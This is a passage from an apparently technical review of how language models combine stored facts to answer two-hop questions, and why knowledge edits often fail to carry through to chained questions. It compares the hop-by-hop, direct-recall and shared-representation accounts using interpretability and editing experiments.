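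Depth cannot be the whole explanation, because ROME fails on most questions even when the edited fact is the first link in the chain, where an edit to early layers should work. Yao and colleagues explain this with the two types of failure they found in unedited models. After the Mathews edit, the United Kingdom and the relation "capital" both registered more weakly at the last token in models edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit than in one edited with their own method, CaKE. CaKE trains a model to use a new fact in short reasoning tasks. This is a single example, but it fits the idea that the new country never properly reached the second lookup. Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and change only the components of the circuit they identify, including those that route information.

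### From an ordered computation to a stored chain

These experiments read, replace or suppress activity while the model is answering a question, so none of them shows that it stores the two facts as a chain. A network that stored every fact separately could go through the same sequence of steps.

The swap tests suggest that models don't store facts as linked chains. If Claude held Dallas, Texas and Austin as a single unit, we would have no reason to expect swapping Texas for California to produce "Sacramento", which has no particular connection with Dallas. The later layers seem to hold facts about states in a form that works whether the model inferred the state or researchers swapped it in. Most of the swaps that Yao and colleagues made suggest the same for countries. A model could still store some familiar chains, but it doesn't need them to work through the facts in order.

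The small network that Wang and colleagues trained provides more evidence about storage. At first, it seems to have memorised the answer to each two-hop question it saw, which is close to storing chains. The circuit that later replaced this stores single facts instead, with up to two copies of each, one in the lower layers for use as a first hop and one in the upper layers for use as a second. In the version they analysed, the training data had nine two-hop combinations for every fact available for combining. Memorising everything would therefore take ten stored items per fact, compared with at most two for the circuit. Wang and colleagues argue that training eventually favours the circuit because it is more efficient.

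How training had used a fact does seem to have affected where that network stored it, without tying the fact to one particular chain. Nothing in training pushed the upper layers to store a copy of a fact that had never appeared as a second hop. The researchers never used 5% of the facts in combinations, and after 2 million training steps the network still showed no sign of being able to combine them.

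If large models are similar, the Mathews edit would not require changing what the model stores about London. But if the model also stores a later copy of Mathews's citizenship, that copy would need to change too. Otherwise the model could still give the old country whenever a question describes Mathews without naming him.

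## The view that many answers are recalled directly

A model may also be able to recall the answer to the Mathews question directly, going from his name to Washington D.C. without working out his country.

Training rewards a model for predicting the right next token however it arrives at it, so the model has no particular reason to prefer the longer route. It could learn "capital of the country of citizenship" as a single relation and store Mathews's answer under it like any other fact. Both routes give the same answer until one of the linked facts is edited, so answers from an unedited model don't reveal which route it used. If many answers come from direct recall, edited models fail on chained questions because those answers are stored separately from the edited fact and the edit doesn't change them.

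### Early evidence from training text

The first detailed case for this view concerns models that are now old. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024), Ju, Chen and colleagues took 3,000 chains from MQuAKE and counted how often each chain's first subject and final answer appear together. They searched Wikipedia and a sample of about 10 billion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of training text. In Wikipedia, more than two-thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once, and some did so more than 10,000 times.

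One question asks for the citizenship of Twitter's CEO. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appear together 35,435 times in Wikipedia, so a model could guess the answer without knowing who ran the company. Another question asks for the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country of citizenship. "Jerry Rivers" and the answer, "Donald Trump", never appear together in either collection, so a model would probably have to identify the country first.

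A model may not use every association in its training text, so Ju and colleagues looked for knowledge neurons in GPT-J, the units in the MLP layers that contribute most to a given answer. They scored each neuron by raising its activity in steps from zero to its normal value and adding up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded. If the model answers a chained question by recalling the single facts, the neurons behind those facts should matter for the chained question too. The overlap between the two sets of neurons was 2.9% for pairs that appeared together more than ten times and 3.4% for rarer pairs. A lower overlap for the more frequent pairs is consistent with direct recall, but both overlaps are tiny, and a difference of half a percentage point is weak evidence.

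Their editing results are more informative. They edited GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with three methods, including ROME and MEMIT, and asked each chained question in three phrasings. They attributed a failure to a shortcut when the edited model got every individual fact right but still gave the old answer to the chained question. Depending on the model and method, this happened with at least one phrasing in 15% to 24% of the items. Other wrong answers from models that got every individual fact right were more common, at 39% to 58%. When the old answer came back in all three phrasings, the subject and the answer had appeared together more often, on average, in Wikipedia.

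Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts for pairs that appeared together more than ten times, by setting the neurons behind the chained answer to zero. In Llama 2 edited with ROME, this reduced the share of items with an old answer from 32% to 25%, but raised the share with a correct answer only from 17.7% to 19.2%. Most of the old answers that disappeared were apparently replaced by other wrong ones. Even before the neurons were set to zero, the 17.7% success rate for frequent pairs was higher than the 12.2% for the full set of items. Direct recall explains why frequent pairs were more likely to keep the old answer, but not why they were also more likely to update.

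*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) gives a higher estimate. The researchers located the neurons for each of two facts and measured their activity while a model answered the two-hop question correctly. If either set was much less active than when the model answered a single-fact question, they classed the answer as a shortcut. By this standard, shortcuts made up 28% of the correct answers in Llama 3 8B, 39% in Llama 2 7B and 44% in Mistral 7B. When the prompt included examples of written reasoning, the shares fell to 2%, 11% and 9%.

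In most of these shortcuts, it was the first fact that seemed unused, but this may be a result of how the researchers located its neurons. They used questions whose answer was the bridge entity, so some of those neurons may help the model output "United States" rather than identify the country. Those neurons could be inactive when the country is only a step towards another answer.

### Answers with no readable middle step

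Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the bridge entity itself. They used 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)), where f turns the input x into a middle item and g turns that item into the answer. Some tasks chain two facts, such as a landmark's country and that country's capital. Others combine two arithmetic steps or ask for the opposite of an English word in another language.

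Each prompt contained ten inputs with their answers, followed by a new input. In one task, the input might be the film *Cape Fear* and the answer 1942, the year its director, Martin Scorsese, was born. The prompt doesn't mention directors or birth years, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out such descriptions to avoid steering the model towards working in steps. Questions in editing tests do describe the bridge entity, so direct recall may be less common there.

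They concentrated on Llama 3 3B, a small open model. They kept only examples in which the model got both single steps and the combined question right, and only the 12 tasks with at least ten such examples. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the tokens from the new input onwards and recorded the middle item's rank. The score was the reciprocal of the rank, so first place counts as 1, second as 0.5 and tenth as 0.1. The highest score at any layer measures how visible the middle item became on the way to the answer.

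Two tasks of the same form gave opposite results. When the model had to translate an English word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym was clearly visible before the Spanish word. Given "bogus", the model should reach "authentic" before "auténtico". When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared with no sign of the director beforehand.

Most individual examples also fell clearly on one side or the other, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Nearly all the Spanish examples showed the middle item, and nearly all the film examples did not. A task that adds 100 to a number and doubles the result produced a more even spread. Four other models, with up to 13 billion parameters, showed similar splits.

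Across tasks, the visibility of the middle item was only weakly related to accuracy. A linear fit on one explained 22% of the variation in the other (r² = 0.22). Direct recall therefore looks more like a second way of getting answers right than a fault.

The director may have been present in a form that the logit lens could not read. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested the lens on 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B could answer. Where the model stated the fact, the lens ranked the object among the top ten tokens 78% of the time. At the end of a phrase that described the object without naming it, the figure was at most 0.1% between layers 8 and 26. Other experiments by Shi indicate that the model does use the state at that position, so failing to detect the bridge entity there with the logit lens is weak evidence that the model never found it.

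The same lens did reveal the English opposites, so the difference between the two tasks still needs explaining. Part of the reason may be that an opposite is often a single token, whereas the lens can detect only the first token of a director's name, and "Martin" fits many people.

Khandelwal and Pavlick checked their readings with activation patching. They paired tasks that share a first step, such as giving a word's opposite in German or in Spanish. They then copied the state in which the middle item was most visible from a German run into a Spanish run on a different word. If the state carries the opposite of the word from the German run, the model should now give that opposite in Spanish. In these language tasks, the patch removed most of the support for the original answer. It gave some support to the expected Spanish word and slightly more to the German one.

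The effects were smaller in examples that had shown no bridge entity, as direct recall predicts. However, the test could not cover the film task, the clearest case of a missing bridge entity, because no other task shares its first step.

### Tasks that amount to a single shift

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the route depends on how a model represents the inputs and answers. Every token has an input embedding, its vector before the first layer, and an output vector in the unembedding matrix. The model tends to output the token whose output vector best matches the model's final state.

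In geometry, a translation moves every point by the same distance in the same direction. A task is a translation in embedding space if adding one fixed vector, b, to each input embedding brings it close to the output vector of the right answer:

u(g(f(x))) ≈ e(x) + b

Here e(x) is the input embedding and u(g(f(x))) is the output vector of the answer. In a well-known example from older word embeddings, the step from France to Paris is roughly the same as the step from Japan to Tokyo. If a similar step led from films to their directors' birth years, a model could learn it and find the year without identifying the director.

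For each task, the researchers estimated b from 100 examples and tested it on the rest by measuring how closely the direction of e(x) + b matched that of the correct output vector. When an input had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' embeddings, and they used only the first token of each answer. The better a translation fitted a task, the less visible the task's middle item was, with an r² of 0.65 in Llama 3 3B and an average of 0.66 across all the models they tested.

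This is the best available clue to when models recall directly, but it comes from only about a dozen tasks in each model. When Khandelwal and Pavlick measured visibility with a form of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens, the r² in Llama 3 3B fell to 0.30. A good fit also doesn't mean that the shift finds the right answer. Birth years probably have similar output vectors, so a shift from films to years in general could fit well without separating 1942 from 1946. The model would still need some way to get from *Cape Fear* to the right birth year, and the fit doesn't show what that is.

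### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

The order in which entities appear also challenges the hop-by-hop view. If a model works through a chain in order, the first bridge entity should become readable before anything that depends on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* tests this on MQuAKE questions with two, three and four hops. It applies Patchscopes to questions that a model answered correctly and for which it also knew every individual fact in the chain. This left 1,214 questions for Llama 3 8B and 408 for GPT-J. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable.

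| Model and question length | First bridge entity, end of the first subject | Final answer, last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the final answer on average, as expected, in both Llama and GPT-J. On four-hop questions in Llama, the final answer became readable more than a layer before the first bridge entity, which the researchers call layer-order inversion. GPT-J's averages did not show this inversion, even at four hops.

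Individual questions vary a good deal around the averages. Among the Llama questions in which both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. Inversion is therefore fairly common even in two-hop questions, where the answer comes second on average.

Some of these early readings are probably noise, since a 32-layer model is unlikely to have the answer to a four-hop question by layer 4. When a state from an early layer contains little information, Patchscopes may produce text about a common entity, such as a large country, that happens to be the answer. The measure takes the earliest layer at which an entity appears, so a single chance match can make an answer look early. Longer chains may also end in common entities more often, in which case noise alone would produce more inversion as the number of hops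 grows.

The researchers tried to remove such guesses by comparing each generated text with the original question and discarding the 90% that resembled it least. The answer still came first in Llama's four-hop questions, but by less than one layer. It came at layer 5.76 against 5.93 when they ranked the texts across the whole dataset, and at layer 5.10 against 5.88 when they ranked them for each question separately. Resemblance to the question is also an imperfect test, because a random sentence about a country may resemble a question about countries. Counting how often equally common wrong answers appear in the same layers would be more convincing.

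### Recalling many facts and then choosing

To explain the inversion, *Layer-Order Inversion* proposes that models recall facts broadly and then extract the one needed for the answer. In the early layers, MLPs make many related facts available at once, some more strongly than others. In the later layers, attention selects the relevant information.

The recall works in two directions. In vertical recall, successive layers build up facts at one token, much as in the hop-by-hop view. In horizontal recall, the words read so far bring up facts further along the chain at a later token, even if the model has not yet identified the entities in between. In the Mathews question, the words "capital" and "country" and the name of an American baseball player might make "Washington D.C." a strong candidate at the last token before the model has identified the United States.

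The researchers write the probability of an answer as a sum over possible paths:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(path | question) × P(answer | path, question)

On this view, one path goes through the bridge entities in order and another goes directly to the answer. The ordered circuit is then only the most likely path, which would explain why it stands out on two-hop questions. But an account that allows any mixture of paths can fit almost any order of readings, so the causal test matters more.

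That test reverses causal tracing. The researchers ran each question normally, ran it again with noise added to the first subject, and then copied one noisy state at a time into the normal run. A large drop in the probability of the right answer means that the answer depended on the clean state that was replaced. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens caused a larger drop than replacing states at the subject, and the drop grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, replacing states at the last tokens had much less effect than replacing states at the subject.

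The researchers take the GPT-J result as a sign that early recall at the end of the question acts like an intuition, which can sway the answer without taking part in the earlier steps. They acknowledge that this is still a hypothesis. The disturbed states may have carried the subject or the relation rather than the answer. The two main findings also come from different models, and neither model shows an early answer that clearly drives the output. In Llama, the answer was readable before the first bridge entity on four-hop questions, but the early states at the last tokens mattered little. In GPT-J, those states mattered a lot, but on average the answer became readable only after the bridge entity.

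Both models are small by current standards, and GPT-J is also old. The researchers lacked the resources to test models with 70 billion parameters. The early signal had more influence in the weaker model, so it may matter less in larger ones, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Editing the first link of a suspected shortcut

Yao and colleagues, who defend the hop-by-hop view, tested direct recall by editing facts. They selected two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B could answer even when the first relation was missing, the kind that Biran and colleagues had discarded. They then changed the first fact with AlphaEdit and asked the full question again.

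The edited model gave the new answer in about 65% of cases. If it had been relying on an association between the first subject and the answer, it should have kept giving the old one. The edit supplies only the new country, not its capital, so the model almost certainly used the country to find the capital. Apparently, a model asked for the capital of the Eiffel Tower can fill in the missing words "the country of". A correct answer to an incomplete question is therefore poor evidence of direct recall, and tests that discard such questions may also discard some real two-step reasoning.

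The 65% is also surprisingly high. Shi used AlphaEdit on the same model and got 30% and 46% on two sets of MQuAKE questions in which only the first fact had changed. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it doesn't suggest that answers to questions with suspected shortcuts are harder to update than other answers.

The remaining 35% could include some direct recall. Yao and colleagues report only the overall figure, so it's unclear how many of these answers were old ones and how many were new mistakes. The test also shows what the model did after the edit, which may differ from what it did before. AlphaEdit writes the new country into the representation of the subject, and a strong new signal there might override an association that the model used to rely on, so a model with both routes available could switch from one to the other.

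### Two explanations for an old answer

Even when an edited model returns the old answer, direct recall may not be the reason. In one of Shi's examples, fine-tuning had taught Qwen2.5-7B that gelato comes from Portugal, but the model still named Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. It may have linked gelato directly to Rome. In Shi's explanation, the model can answer "Portugal" when asked about gelato, but its internal state at the end of "the country where gelato originated" still represents Italy, so later layers correctly look up Italy's capital.

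The measurements support this for many questions. After fine-tuning, the state at the end of the description was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of cases. Shi then replaced that state with the model's own representation of the new entity and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55% in Qwen2.5-7B and to 35–51% in two other models. The replacement doesn't weaken any association between "gelato" and "Rome", so where it corrected the answer, no such association was strong enough to determine it. However, these figures cover all the chained questions, not just those with old answers.

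Another of Shi's experiments fits direct recall better. In unedited models, Shi stopped every later token from attending to the end of the description, where the bridge entity should be. This removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers. For the rest, the models may have recalled the answer directly from the subject, or they may have worked out the bridge entity again at a later token, which could still attend to the subject's name.

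### What direct recall predicts for Mathews

If a model answers the Mathews question by direct recall, it should keep answering "Washington D.C." after the edit, even if the edit stores the new citizenship correctly. Replacing the model's internal representation of the country would not change the answer either. Asking the model to write out its reasoning should help, because the model would then have to name the country first.

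Direct recall also predicts that some answers will be inconsistent with each other. A model might have a direct association for the capital of Mathews's country but none for its currency, and so answer "Washington D.C." for the capital and "the pound" for the currency. If the model were still using the old country internally, as Shi suggests for gelato, it should usually answer "the dollar" to the currency question.

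The reported answers don't match the prediction. Yao and colleagues introduce the example by saying that edited models still answer "Washington D.C.", but none of the failed edits in their case study produced that answer. Besides "Moscow" and "Birmingham", they report "not known" from a model edited with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Mathews may be a poor candidate for direct recall, since text about a baseball player is unlikely to mention Washington D.C.

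A question about Twitter is a better candidate for direct recall. One MQuAKE item changes the citizenship of Jack Dorsey, whom the dataset lists as the company's CEO, from the United States to Latvia. A model that associates Twitter with the United States could learn the new fact perfectly and still give the old answer when asked about the citizenship of Twitter's CEO. Its weights would then link Twitter to the United States directly, not through Dorsey. To correct the answer, an editor would have to find and change that link as well, even though the text of the edit does not mention Twitter.

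## The view that facts are separate and meet through a shared representation

A model with no direct link between Eddie Mathews and Washington D.C. may still be able to name the capital of his country. On this view, the weights store each fact separately, with no chain between them, and two facts combine only while the model is answering a question. The first fact produces the bridge entity, here the United States, and the second takes it as input. This requires the two facts to share a format. The hidden state that represents the United States at the end of "the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of" must be one that later layers can use to look up a capital.

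In the notation of the hop-by-hop view, the output of F₁ has to be a valid input to F₂, but learning the two facts separately doesn't guarantee this. When a training sentence ends in "United States", the model learns to produce a final state that matches the output vectors for that name. When a sentence begins "The capital of the United States is", the model learns to work from the name's input embeddings. The model could therefore learn both facts perfectly and still represent the country in two unrelated ways.

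### Facts that work only as a first step

Wang and colleagues found that their small network could never combine facts that appeared in training only on their own. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used nearly the same set-up to find out which step fails. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, along with 273,600 two-hop combinations. They reserved 2,000 of the facts (5%) and left them out of all the training combinations. The test questions were all new, and used reserved facts for the first step, the second step, both or neither.

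| Reserved facts in the question | Ordinary model | Model with shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 100% | 100% |
| First step only | over 80% | 97% |
| Second step only | about 0% | 97% |
| Both steps | about 0% | 84% |

The ordinary model could start a chain with a fact that it had never used in one. This is hard to explain if the model stores chains as units, because no training example had connected that fact to a further one. But the model never learned to use such a fact as the second step, even after 3.5 million training steps. Facts are therefore not completely independent of how training used them. The model needed training examples that used a fact as a second step, though not with the same first step as in the test.

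### The same entity reached from different facts

If facts meet through a shared representation, the state for the United States should be much the same whichever person's citizenship led to it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by patching. Using the logit lens, they had found that the bridge entity was ready by layer 5, at the token for the first relation. They then took a two-hop question from the training data and replaced the state at that point with the state the model produced for the same entity in a different single fact. In the Mathews question, this would mean inserting the state from "the country that Toni Morrison was a citizen of". If the two states are interchangeable, the answer should still be "Washington D.C."

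Early in training, the model seldom gave the right answer after the swap. States from facts that had appeared in combinations became interchangeable first, at about the time the model began to answer new combinations of those facts. States from reserved facts became interchangeable later, as accuracy rose on questions with a reserved first step. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using the state. The researchers also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, in case the original answer was already present at that token.

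The match in timing is only a correlation, but the swaps are direct evidence that the second step does not depend on which fact supplied the entity.

### Why the second step fails

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to training on single facts, which doesn't train the upper layers to look facts up, as two-hop questions require. When a model is asked for the capital of the United States, the lower layers retrieve "Washington D.C." by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question whose first step leads to the United States, the lower layers retrieve only the country, so the upper layers must look up its capital.

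Two tests support this explanation. A linear map could predict the model's final state from its layer-5 state almost perfectly for single facts, but clearly less well for two-hop questions. The researchers also stopped the relation token from attending to the subject in layers 6 to 8, which had little effect on single facts. But when they cut off the bridge entity in the same layers of a two-hop question, accuracy fell almost to zero.

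They then gave the upper layers the missing training by presenting the reserved facts as hidden states instead of tokens. The model saw no new two-hop combinations, but it became much better at questions whose second step used a reserved fact. This result fits the new explanation, but it also fits the older one from Wang and colleagues, that the upper layers need their own copy of a fact. The extra training would have stored the reserved facts in those layers too.

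### Using the same layers twice

A model can avoid the problem by running the same layers twice, as a looped transformer does. Zhang and colleagues made the lower four layers and the upper four share one set of weights. The first pass finds the bridge entity, and the second uses the same weights to look up the next fact. This model answered 97% of questions with only a reserved second step and 84% of those with two reserved facts. An appendix gives lower figures for the shared-weight model, 60% for two reserved facts and 80% for a reserved first step. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, a similar model answered 79% of questions with a reserved second step and 66% of those with two reserved facts.

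Sharing weights could help in two ways, and *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) emphasises one of them, storage. A second pass through the same layers can reach every fact that the first pass could, so the model doesn't need a second copy of the facts for the second hop. The paper compares an ordinary eight-layer model with a four-layer block run twice. The ordinary model could find the bridge entity from held-out facts but never managed the second hop, while the looped model eventually learned to do both.

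The other benefit is a more consistent format. The shared layers receive token embeddings on the first pass and their own output on the second, which creates an incentive during training to make the two alike. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the layer-5 state for a bridge entity the model had worked out and the layer-1 state for the same entity when the question named it. This similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was close to 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one.

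They also tried to get the same benefit without sharing weights, by training the two halves separately on all the single facts. Accuracy stayed high when the second step was reserved, but was only 25% when the first step was reserved and 15% when both were. Since both halves had learned every fact, storage alone is unlikely to explain the looped model's success.

### Teaching a model that an entity is itself

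Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested the format more directly. They trained GPT-2 models on invented single facts, without any two-hop questions. They then took the state that a model produced after a subject and its first relation, and inserted it in place of the bridge entity's name in a question about the second fact. The model failed completely at answering, even though the inserted state came from a fact it had learned.

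The researchers then added training examples that they call identity bridges, in which the input and the target are the same bridge entity's name. For Mathews, the example would be "United States → United States". With these examples, every type of model they tried could answer at least some two-hop questions. Three newer designs were nearly perfect when each subject led to only one bridge entity, though accuracy fell as the number of bridge entities per subject rose to nine. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the proportion left intact.

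Large language models probably don't need these special examples, because ordinary text already teaches them to repeat names. Lin and colleagues tested this by asking successive versions of OLMo 2, an open model, to repeat a token. They concluded that pretraining provides something like an identity bridge.

The way the examples work is awkward for the view that facts stay separate. Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer model that scores an answer c by adding the support it gets from each token in the question:

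score(c) = W[a, c] + W[r₁, c] + W[r₂, c]

Here a is the subject, r₁ and r₂ are the relations, and each row of W lists how strongly one token supports each possible answer. The relations are the same for every subject, so only the subject's row can single out the right answer. Mathews's row must therefore favour Washington D.C., although no training example mentions the two together.

The identity example makes this happen indirectly. The identity example raises the score for "United States" in the United States row, and the fact about its capital raises the score for "Washington D.C." Mathews's row also has a higher score for "United States", because of his citizenship. Training tends to produce a matrix with few independent patterns, so Mathews's row picks up the rest of the United States pattern, including the higher score for "Washington D.C." Lin and colleagues prove that, in a simple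 case with many entities, the one-layer model answers every two-hop question correctly with identity examples and fails without them.

They call this solution a shortcut and think that standard transformers often use it too. To look for evidence in pretrained models, they fine-tuned several on single facts and gave them prompts with the first relation missing, such as "the novel was born in the city of". When fine-tuning enabled a model to answer the full question, it also made the two-hop answer to the shortened prompt more likely. But this doesn't establish a direct association, because a model can fill in a missing step, as the edited answers about the Eiffel Tower suggested.

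The shortcut in the one-layer model also differs from the suspected one for Twitter because it comes from a resemblance between Mathews's row and the row for his country, not from text that mentions Mathews and Washington D.C. together. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, prove a related result for another simplified transformer. If training teaches the model to give the same output for two inputs, their representations become nearly parallel, and a property that the model learns for one transfers to the other. An identity example creates such a pair, because "United States" now leads to the same output as Mathews's citizenship. Neither proof covers editing, but if large models behave like this, an edit that made Mathews resemble the United Kingdom in the right way should also make the model give London as the capital of his country.

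### How a new fact comes to support inferences

Pretrained models can sometimes use a newly learned fact in this way. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned OLMo-7b on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They tested whether the model expected the people in his city to speak Japanese. They measured the rank of the right answer among a fixed set of options, where 0 is best. Before fine-tuning, the model scored between 9 and 10. This measure is more lenient than requiring the model to write the answer, which may partly explain why their results look better than those of most editing tests.

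In their account, fine-tuning stores the new fact in a few components. Earlier components supply the input that retrieves it, and later ones turn the result into an answer. Most of this machinery already exists before the model learns the fact, so the fact has to be stored where the machinery can use it. The researchers tested this by freezing some of the 32 layers during fine-tuning. The table gives the average rank of the right answer to the two-hop questions.

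| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model still learned the single facts perfectly with either set of layers frozen. But a fact stored only in the last eight layers was of little use as the first step of an inference, and one stored only in the first 24 was of little use as the second step. Where training stores a fact can therefore affect which inferences it supports, even when the model can repeat it equally well.

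Feng and colleagues also studied how a model learns the later components. They assigned an animal to each city, such as the tiger to Tokyo, and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained a model on the "dax" sentences and then on the "wug" sentences, and recorded how the weights changed in the second stage. They then added that change to another copy of the model, which had learned a different pairing of people and cities.

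The modified copy mostly gave the animal that matched each person's new city, whereas it should have given their old animal if the second stage had only stored pairs of people and animals. The average rank of the new animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 in a control that used the weight change from training on the "wug" sentences alone. This is some of the best evidence for separate facts, because the model could apply what it had learned about Tokyo to anyone it associated with Tokyo. The separation was incomplete, since the model had also memorised some of the original pairs, whose average rank improved from 8.55 to 3.30.

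The order of training also mattered. A model that learned the "wug" sentences before the "dax" ones was much worse at drawing the same kind of inference about new people. While learning the "wug" sentences, it had no stored cities to draw on, so it could do little except memorise the animals.

### The layers that read the bridge entity

Shi tested whether edited models have the same problem with format. The experiments use questions that combine an edited fact with an unedited one, in that order, as in the Mathews example, so the answer is never the newly written object. Shi calls these two-hop-curse questions, after Balesni and colleagues' name for the failure.

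Shi first used unedited models to find the layers in which the second hop uses the bridge entity. In the Mathews question, the test would replace the state at the end of "the country of citizenship of Eddie Mathews" with the same model's state for the country in "This is about the United States". Accuracy was 3% to 6% without replacement and reached 20% to 26% when Shi replaced the state in an early or middle layer. It was 22% to 34% when the question named the country. All these figures are low partly because Shi included chains whose second fact the models might not have known.

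Replacement worked best between layers 2 and 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, and in a similar range in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. It worked less well in later layers, apparently because the model had already begun to use the old state.

Shi tested where this reading ends by blocking later tokens' attention to the end of the description, starting at a given layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 86% of the correct answers stayed correct when the block started at layer 22, and 99% did when it started at layer 24. The corresponding end points were layer 18 in Llama-3-8B and layer 26 in Qwen3-8B. Shi uses the term "reading window" for the range of layers in which the second hop uses the bridge entity.

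An edit therefore has to produce the new country within this window, which fine-tuning often fails to do. Shi measured how far the state at the end of the description was from the model's own state for the new entity, on a scale where 0 means identical. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the typical distance rose slightly, from 0.70 before the edit to 0.79 after fine-tuning. The share of questions in which the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one rose only modestly, from 23% to 38%. Fine-tuning seems to have disturbed the old representation more than it created the new one. Results for CaKE were almost the same, at 0.82 and 37%.

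The wrong answers fit this explanation. One edit changed the country of origin of the band the Fireballs to England. When Shi asked for the head of state of the band's country of origin, the fine-tuned model answered "England". It had learned to output the country's name but did not use the country to find its head of state. Depending on the model and method, between 25% and 56% of the errors gave the new bridge entity, in this case England, as the final answer.

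### Replacing one hidden state

If the form of the bridge entity is the problem, correcting that one state should restore the answer. In Shi's replacement test it often did, raising accuracy in edited versions of Qwen2.5-7B from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one in the same place gave at most 20% accuracy, so the improvement depended on which entity was inserted, not just on disturbing the state.

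The reverse test used models edited with LEGIBLE, Shi's method, which trains the bridge state to match the new entity. Putting the old entity back reduced accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%. So the new entity at that point was enough to correct many answers, and many answers depended on it.

Shi also inserted the new entity into unedited models, which had never learned the edited fact. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the answer that follows from the new entity to 68% of questions, Llama-3-8B to 57% and Qwen3-8B to 58%. Without the replacement, the same models combined their original facts correctly in 51%, 43% and 45% of cases. The comparison is loose because the two sets of answers depend on different second facts, but it suggests that models often hold even familiar facts in a form that the next step cannot fully use.

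Methods that do not train the bridge state directly show the same pattern on individual questions. With plain fine-tuning, CaKE and a third method, the models correctly answered 36% to 45% of questions when the bridge state was closer to the new entity in most of the reading window, and 14% to 24% of the others. Across 18 ways of editing Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy closely followed how often the state was closer to the new entity (r = 0.95). Several of the 18 were variants of LEGIBLE, which is designed to bring the two states together. AlphaEdit, which is not designed to do this, also fits the pattern. Its bridge states were closer to the new entity in 68% of the window, and the edited model correctly answered 53% of the questions.

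On this view, changing one link can be enough for the Mathews edit. If the model represents his country as the United Kingdom when later layers use that representation, those layers can retrieve London without any change to what they store about the United Kingdom. An edit that only makes the model output "United Kingdom" would not be enough.

Shi's replacement is made during a run, so it shows what an edit should achieve but not how to change the weights to achieve it. It also helps only when the edited fact is the first step. If an edit changes the second step, for example by giving the United Kingdom a new capital, the state for the country may already be correct, and the new fact has to be where the second lookup can use it. Even with the replacement, edited versions of Qwen2.5-7B failed on about 45% of questions, although the unedited models knew between 86% and 91% of the second facts.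 Later tokens can still attend to the subject's name, and the model may retrieve the old country from it.

### Arriving in time and arriving in a usable form

In both this view and the hop-by-hop view, the model has to find Mathews's country before it can look up the capital, so evidence that the two steps happen in order supports both. They differ over why a model that knows both facts can still fail. In the hop-by-hop view, the main reason is that the bridge entity arrives too late, too weakly or not at all, whereas in this view it arrives in a form that the next step cannot use.

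The two problems are hard to separate in an ordinary transformer, because each layer has its own weights. When Biran and colleagues moved a state to an earlier layer, they gave the model more layers to finish the computation, but they also passed the state to layers that may have been better suited to processing it. Their repairs could have worked for either reason.

Looped models allow a cleaner test, because the second pass has all the layers and facts of the first. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one on invented facts about two separate groups of entities, with two-hop examples from only one group. After the first pass, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 for both groups. Even with the bridge entity and the facts available to the second pass, the model correctly answered only 71.1% of new questions about the group in the two-hop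 examples and 8.3% about the other.

The state that carried the bridge entity was only loosely aligned with the entity's token embedding, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Without changing the weights, Fu and colleagues mixed into this state the embedding of the entity the logit lens ranked first. A mixture with 10% of the embedding raised accuracy on the unpractised group to 25.9%, and one with about 50% brought both groups close to 100%. The embedding added no information about the answer, so most of the failures must have come from how the bridge entity was represented.

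Zhang and Chen (2026) ran the opposite test in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, using a looped model that passes the bridge entity to the second pass as a token embedding. The model answered 99% of questions about the unpractised group correctly. When they trained the same design to pass on a hidden state instead, accuracy was 2%, even though that state predicted the right entity at least 99.9% of the time.

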